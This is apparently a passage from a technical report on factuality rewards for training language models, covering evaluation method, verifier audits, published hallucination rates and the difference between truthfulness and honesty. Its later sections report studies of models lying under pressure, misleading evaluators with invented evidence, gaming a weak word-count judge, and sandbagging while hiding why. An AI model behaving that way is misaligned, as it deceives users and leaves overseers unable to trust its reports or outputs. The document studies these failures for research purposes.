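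The ranking changed too. FLAME and the three-term reward scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, significantly so for the three-term reward. Training may have shifted the answers towards facts that appear in encyclopaedias, but the aggregate figures cannot confirm this. A builder would have to look at which claims changed.

Other choices add noise or shift the scale:

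- The verifier extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses when it scored them twice.
- Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although the large losses of FAITH and the three-term reward remained.
- A newly generated version of the LongFact questions shifted scores by about 19 points for a model whose weights had not changed.
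- FAITH's precision on the non-biography prompts was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when the researchers left them out.

A published score is therefore a poor baseline for a new model. The builder needs to score the starting model again, with the same prompts, verifier and rules.

### The audit of 300 claims

Two of the study's authors independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six versions of the model. They chose equal numbers from each combination of verdict and relevance label, and neither saw the automatic labels. Each read the claim, its context and the evidence, then judged whether the evidence supported the claim. They agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Elsewhere in the data, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a list and marked them as supported.

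The annotators gave the same support label to 78% of the claims that both could judge. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Similarly, the relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so irrelevant claims probably have a smaller effect than the filter's results indicate.

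These rates allow a rough correction. If people confirm a share a of accepted claims and a share b of rejected ones, and P is the measured precision, then

corrected precision = a · P + (1 − b) · (1 − P)

For the untrained model's biographies, this gives 0.97 × 0.351 + 0.35 × 0.649 = 0.57, so the available evidence may support about 57% of the claims, compared with the 35% VeriScore reported. The correction is approximate because it leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed and combines six versions of the model.

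Wrong rejections matter most in comparing models when one version has more of them than another, for example because it writes about less widely documented facts.

### A test procedure

Before training, the builder should choose the test prompts, the scoring rules and the smallest gain that would justify the cost. The test should compare at least the starting model, the model after supervised training and the final model. Without the second of these, the builder could mistake a gain from supervised training for an effect of the reward.

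All versions of the model should answer the same prompts, and the verifier should score them in the same session. Evaluators can then measure the change on each prompt, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions. When Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points. They also ran a paired comparison of the released FactAlign model and its starting model on 190 prompts, and measured a gain of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many prompts, or 760.

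The second step is to test the policy with a verifier it was not trained against. For their final test, Chen and colleagues changed the models that extract and check claims, but kept VeriScore's rules and the search engine. A stronger test would also change the source of evidence, for example to Wikipedia, or replace claim extraction with a check of the whole response. If the gain appears under only one verifier, the builder should read the claims the two verifiers disagree on before trusting either.

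Planted errors can show whether the second verifier works. A builder can take answers with 25 human-confirmed claims each and make five of the claims in each answer false. Measured precision should then fall by 20 points. If it falls by only ten, the verifier is probably missing about half of the planted errors.

For long answers, the report should give the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, precision, and the share of answers with no claims. It should also give the results after relevance filtering and a win rate from a judge not used in training. For short questions, it should give the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with the score when the model has to answer.

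A builder should then run general benchmarks. Training with the three-term reward lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 41.6% to 23.1%, and nearly all of the drop came from the supervised stage. Fewer than 1% of the trained model's answers followed the format that the training required, so not even the format carried over to short questions. The benchmarks should include ordinary instructions, reasoning problems and questions about a supplied document. Some of the documents should contradict what the model learned earlier, because a policy trained to rely on its memory may become worse at following a supplied text.

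The builder should also repeat the training with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the sampled rollouts. Testing one trained model on more prompts cannot replace this. Suppose three runs gain 1, 4 and 7 points. The average gain is 4, but the 95% confidence interval is about −3.5 to 11.5, so the method might have no effect. With five runs and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.3 to 7.7. If full runs are too expensive to repeat, several shorter ones can at least show how much the results vary.

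Finally, people should check a sample of claims from both the starting and the final model, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include both accepted and rejected claims, as in the audit. With 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims per model, and error rates like VeriScore's, each model's corrected precision has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and the difference between the two models has a margin of about ±9. That is enough to detect a badly biased verifier or confirm a gain of 20 points, but not a gain of 2.

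### Which number reveals which failure

The examples come from results in this section and earlier ones.

| Failure | Number that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become very short | Claims per answer | FAITH's biographies fell from 27.6 claims to 0.6 while precision rose |
| The policy adds filler | Supported claims lost to the relevance filter, and the win rate | Adding a detail term to precision raised supported claims to 38.3 but cut the win rate to 36.9% |
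| The policy adds guesses to long answers | Unsupported claims per answer | More weight on detail raised them from 12.8 to 17.0 |
| The policy refuses too often | Correct answers as a share of all questions | KnowRL's fell from 9 to 2 out of 500 |
| The policy guesses at short questions | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | The three-term reward raised them from 15.4% to 53.4% |
| The policy has adapted to the training verifier | Gain under a second verifier | Mask-DPO's lead over DPO shrank from 9.1 points to 2.1 |
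| The verifier rejects supported claims | Share of rejections that people confirm | 65% for VeriScore |
| Training damages other abilities | General benchmarks | TruthfulQA fell by 18.5 points with the three-term reward |
| The reward had little effect | Training reward over time | It rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 |
| The result was luck | Spread between seeds | Unknown for all five methods in the shared comparison |

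### What the laboratories publish

Large developers publish some of these numbers for finished models. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates and the number of correct claims for the GPT-5 models of 2025. In its system card for those models, OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
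|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

If each error rate pools the claims from all answers, combining the rates with the last column implies that gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer than o3, but also 0.5 fewer correct ones. By the same calculation, gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones. The chart doesn't report abstentions or measure relevance. The models could browse the web, so the figures don't measure accuracy from memory.

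Figures may be comparable only within the same system card. According to Aigazine, a news site, the card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If GPT-5 Thinking is the same model that had a rate of 4.5% in the earlier chart, the test must have changed. The share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, while its rate of wrong claims fell.

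In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than the August model. OpenAI charted the error rates but did not give the numbers. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2.

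A factuality score should also be reported with the model's reasoning setting, because a model may check its answer more carefully when it has longer to think. For example, OpenAI states in a document on its August updates to GPT-5.6 that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users and capability tests at the highest.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful change in the training summary in the system card for Anthropic's newest models, so the summary adds nothing new about how Anthropic trains for factuality. OpenAI's published comparisons don't isolate the effect of a factuality reward, because they compare whole models, which may also differ in size, training data and use of search. To show that effect, a laboratory would have to publish results for the same model trained with and without the reward.

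Outside tests allow comparisons between companies, but they need the same care. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience test among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. That condition prevents a model from ranking first by refusing nearly every question. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gave the model's overall score as 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

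Suppose the scale subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. If 4.2% is a share of all questions, the model answered about 58% correctly and left about 38% unanswered. If it is a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, about 56% were right, 2% wrong and 42% unanswered. Publishing all three shares would remove the ambiguity. These figures also go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within ten days that month.

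## What a factuality reward does and does not do for honesty

The tests in the last section measure whether a model's statements are true. Honesty is a different property, because it concerns whether the model believes what it states. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI systems, defines both, along with a third property that connects them:

truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

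honest: if the system states S, then it believes S

undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is also truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest. A system that never states anything is trivially honest and truthful, and a refusal gets the full reward under Binary RAR for the same reason.

Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so researchers use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Asking how firmly a model stands by an answer is a poor way to measure whether it believes that answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes models that followed an instruction to give false answers. Their average estimates of the probability that these answers were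 true ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, while their average confidence in defending them ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Developers who reward calibrated confidence should therefore ask the model for the probability that a claim is true.

### Which cases the reward detects

Suppose a bridge opened in 1934 and the verifier finds that date on the web.

| Model's belief | Model's statement | True | Honest | Factuality reward |
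|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 1934 | Yes | Yes | Credit |
| 1932 | 1932 | No | Yes | No credit |
| 1932 | 1934 | Yes | No | Credit |
| 1934 | 1932 | No | No | No credit |

Suppose the correct date is 1934. A model that believes the date is 1932 loses credit for writing 1932, but gets full credit if it has learned to write 1934 because answers with that date scored well. A lie and an honest mistake also get the same score when both put 1932 in the answer.

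A model does no harm by stating a truth it does not believe, as long as the verifier is right. But the model has learned to predict the verifier's judgments, and the reward does not determine what it will say on questions where the verifier is wrong or absent.

The MASK benchmark shows that a model can be accurate without being honest. It has 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to lie, such as to improve a press statement. A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it stated when questioned neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of scenarios and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Those models are now old, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used the same framework and also found that larger, more capable models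 were not reliably more honest. Neither study isolates the effect of a factuality reward.

Some honesty tests count a model as lying if its answer matches an answer key when the question is worded neutrally but not when the question sounds harmful. If the key is wrong, a true and sincere answer can count as a lie. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a second model checked the key for one such dataset and disputed the official answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

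### The case for rewarding truth

The argument that factuality rewards help alignment is that a policy can exploit raters' mistakes when they decide its score. A verifier's verdict depends on documents that neither the rater nor the policy wrote, so the policy can't raise its score by flattering or impressing a person.

*Truthful AI* adds a reason to prefer truth to honesty as a standard. Outsiders can compare a statement with the world, but they can check honesty only if they can read the system's beliefs. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make it hard to interpret, and training could have the same effect if lying earned more reward. In another example from the paper, a company spokesperson who believes a false statement that her colleagues know to be false is honest, but the company has arguably lied. A system made of several models could mislead people in the same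 way, and its false statements would still fail a standard based on truth.

*Truthful AI* presents an argument about incentives and institutions, not a result from training. Its standard forbids falsehoods that a system could have recognised, but it does not cover true statements chosen to mislead, and it always allows silence. Factual precision has much the same limited scope.

The argument is weaker when the verifier is less independent than it seems. The verifier is usually a language model that reads pages written by people, and some of the rewards described earlier use no evidence during training.

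### Learning the verifier's mistakes

Consistent mistakes in a verifier's verdicts teach the policy something false, while random ones mostly add noise. Suppose most web pages repeat a wrong date for a battle, and the policy gives the right date in six of eight rollouts. The verifier passes only the two with the wrong date. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones −0.58, so training moves the policy away from the correct date, which it probably believes. This makes the model less truthful, and also less honest if it still believes the correct date but states the wrong one.

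Political slant could work the same way. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, including scientific facts and claims from Wikipedia. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually larger for larger models.

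The cause of the political slant is still unclear. Fulay and colleagues had removed the few political examples they found in the training data, at most about 2% of any set. They also trained a simple model that used only short word sequences. It reproduced the slant on only one of the four sets, so wording explains little of it. The direction of the slant also varied by topic. The paper's regression implies that the left-leaning statement led by about 0.23 points on labour unions, while the right-leaning one led by about 0.15 on the death penalty.

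Small leads in reward can matter in training. Under the exact solution from the first section, with β at 0.1, a lead of 0.23 would multiply the odds of the favoured statement by about 10. But Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy, so the claim that a policy would inherit the slant is based on this kind of reasoning.

Later work, such as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), points towards pretraining as a source of the slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in training data and those that models expressed on eight policy issues. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight finished models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). These studies show that the slant persists in newer models, but not how much of it comes from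 training for truth.

The reward models Fulay and colleagues studied score statements without access to evidence, so the results apply most directly to designs such as KLCF's truthfulness model. A pipeline that leaves out opinions and checks the remaining claims against documents is less prone to this kind of slant, but its search results or list of trusted sites can introduce another. A builder can test for both by running matched statements from each side through the whole pipeline before training.

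A verifier's judgment may also depend on who makes the claim. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) gave fact-checking models the same claim from social-media posters with different jobs, and compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Only an open training recipe called Tülu-3 made models more suspicious of posters in lower-status jobs, such as line cooks, and the effect was under one percentage point. Meta's own training of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not have this effect, and none of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, was more suspicious of lower-status posters.

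The effect is too small to worry most builders, but it shows that two verifiers built from the same base model can have different biases, so a replacement verifier needs its own test. The study did not vary who wrote the web pages, which is the cue a search-based verifier would see.

### Errors that people struggle to spot

If a reward removes mainly the errors that are easy to check, the remaining ones will be harder to find. Pang, Ye and colleagues tested this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) with models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each claim within 20 seconds. An error was "obvious" if at least four judged it correctly, and "elusive" if at most two did, or if three did but took a long time. For example, calling a cloudy sky cloudless is an obvious error, and calling a boat wooden is an elusive one.

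The study trained three models with DAPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. It also tested its own version, DAPO-V, which penalises elusive errors more heavily. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Obvious: before | Obvious: DAPO | Elusive: before | Elusive: DAPO | Elusive: DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6% | 23.4% | 72.1% | 55.5% | 45.8% |
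| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6% | 19.4% | 67.3% | 43.2% | 34.9% |

Elusive errors fell under the ordinary reward, but more slowly than obvious ones, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, that share would rise from 59% to 69% for LLaVA.

Ten people then looked for errors in LLaVA's image descriptions. They caught 70% of the errors from the original model, 60% after DAPO and 77.2% after DAPO-V. The test covered only one model and 100 faulty sentences per version, so some of the difference may reflect which sentences the researchers picked. They also prompted the model to make bold guesses about unclear details, which encouraged these errors.

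The lower detection rate doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. LLaVA's error rate on the questions fell from 39.3% to 22.7% with DAPO. Multiplying each rate by the share of errors that people missed gives an undetected error rate of about 11.8% before training and 9.1% after. This estimate is rough because it combines two different tasks, but it suggests that users can face fewer undetected errors even as the typical error becomes harder to spot.

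DAPO-V gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one

−k · (1 − a)

where a is the share of people who judged the claim correctly. If k is 0.5, a wrong answer about the boat (a = 0.2) costs 0.40 and one about the sky (a = 0.8) costs 0.10. The method raises k when the weighted error rate exceeds a budget and lowers it again when the rate falls. It also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the extra weight.

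These results only partly apply to text. Pang and colleagues had a reference answer for every question, so their reward was reliable even on claims that people found difficult. A search-based verifier is least reliable on those claims. Depending on how it treats missing evidence, training could teach the policy to invent details or to leave out obscure truths. Both predictions follow from the reward rules, and the image study does not test them. A builder could test them by asking people to find the errors in answers from before and after training, giving them the same time limit and access to search for both sets.

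### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from models that are now obsolete. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

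On the reading task, training with a reward model based on general user preferences raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 points, and training with a task-specific one, based on judgements of reading-task answers, raised it by 6.0 points. Correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

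The programming result shows that an automatic check does not necessarily solve this problem. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the task, a rule chosen to imitate how people check code. Human approval rose by 14.3 points, and evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. Some programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed on harder cases. Although the reward involved no human opinion during training, the model still learned to make its programs look correct because the tests were too weak.

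A claim-by-claim factuality reward should catch invented evidence if the verifier is good, but it handles selective evidence poorly. An answer with nine accurate quotations chosen to support one false conclusion has a precision of 90%, even though it leaves the reader believing something false. A reward that also includes an LLM judge's preference, as most of the designs in this report do, still partly rewards persuasiveness.

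Changing the approval reward itself can also help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to suppress a reward model's bias towards formatting. In three of four settings, models aligned with preference data from the debiased reward model did better on TruthfulQA than those aligned with data from the unmodified one.

Pang and colleagues more recently tested whether training makes errors more convincing, although they used images. They rewarded correctness instead of approval, and correctness improved, which it did not in the work by Wen and colleagues. People still caught fewer of the remaining errors, which suggests that rewarding truth reduces this problem without removing it.

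### A separate reward for confessing

Another approach is to give honesty its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output after its main answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the main answer's reward, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation.

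In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the reward should favour honesty even if the judge can't tell whether the model broke a rule. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model could deny cheating, which might also fool the judge 50% of the time, or it could show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than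 50% of the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

OpenAI tested this by using a deliberately weak judge for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label each sentence with the required number, whatever its real length. As training went on, its main answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all violations.

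In a follow-up with an improved version, training made the model more likely to state clearly that it had misbehaved, except in a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but omitted the reason, which was to avoid a threshold that would block its release. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.

According to OpenAI, most missed confessions occurred because the model was confused, for example because it did not realise that it had made a mistake. A factuality reward can detect these sincere errors, but it would never show that the model had guessed a date that turned out to be right, which a confession could reveal. The two methods therefore look complementary, although this is an inference from their designs. OpenAI also stresses that confessions report bad behaviour without preventing it, and describes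 the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Where confessions might fail

The critics' main objection is about violations the judge would never notice. In the discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues, one critic argued that a capable model could learn to report what a human would conclude from the visible signs. If the model writes that everything is fine, checking that statement is as hard as checking the original answer.

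The critic also gave a numerical example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing that the model tampered with a measurement, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and penalizing it. If the two penalties are equal, the model gets more reward on average by staying silent. Honesty would earn more only if the penalty for a discovered omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood explanation. One of the developers replied that they were adding a heavy penalty of this kind and exploring judges that use more computation than the policy.

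The word-count experiment doesn't settle this dispute, because its violations are easy to demonstrate once the model points them out. The critic accepts that confessions should work for blatant cheating. The disagreement is about subtle violations and much more capable models, where both sides rely mainly on argument. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer everything the confession asks and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

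### Other ways to train honesty

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so in theory it could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting in a separate adapter, which is switched off while the main model answers. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests. This suggests that training on ordinary factual errors can improve honesty beyond factual questions, if the model is rewarded for admitting the errors.

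*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains models against deceptive answers. This halved the rate at which two models contradicted their own stated beliefs on MASK questions kept out of training. One variant lowered the rate further on the reasoning model QwQ, but it did so because the model often failed to answer the question. In 32% of its responses under pressure, the reasoning never ended, and about 10% of its replies answered a question nobody had asked.
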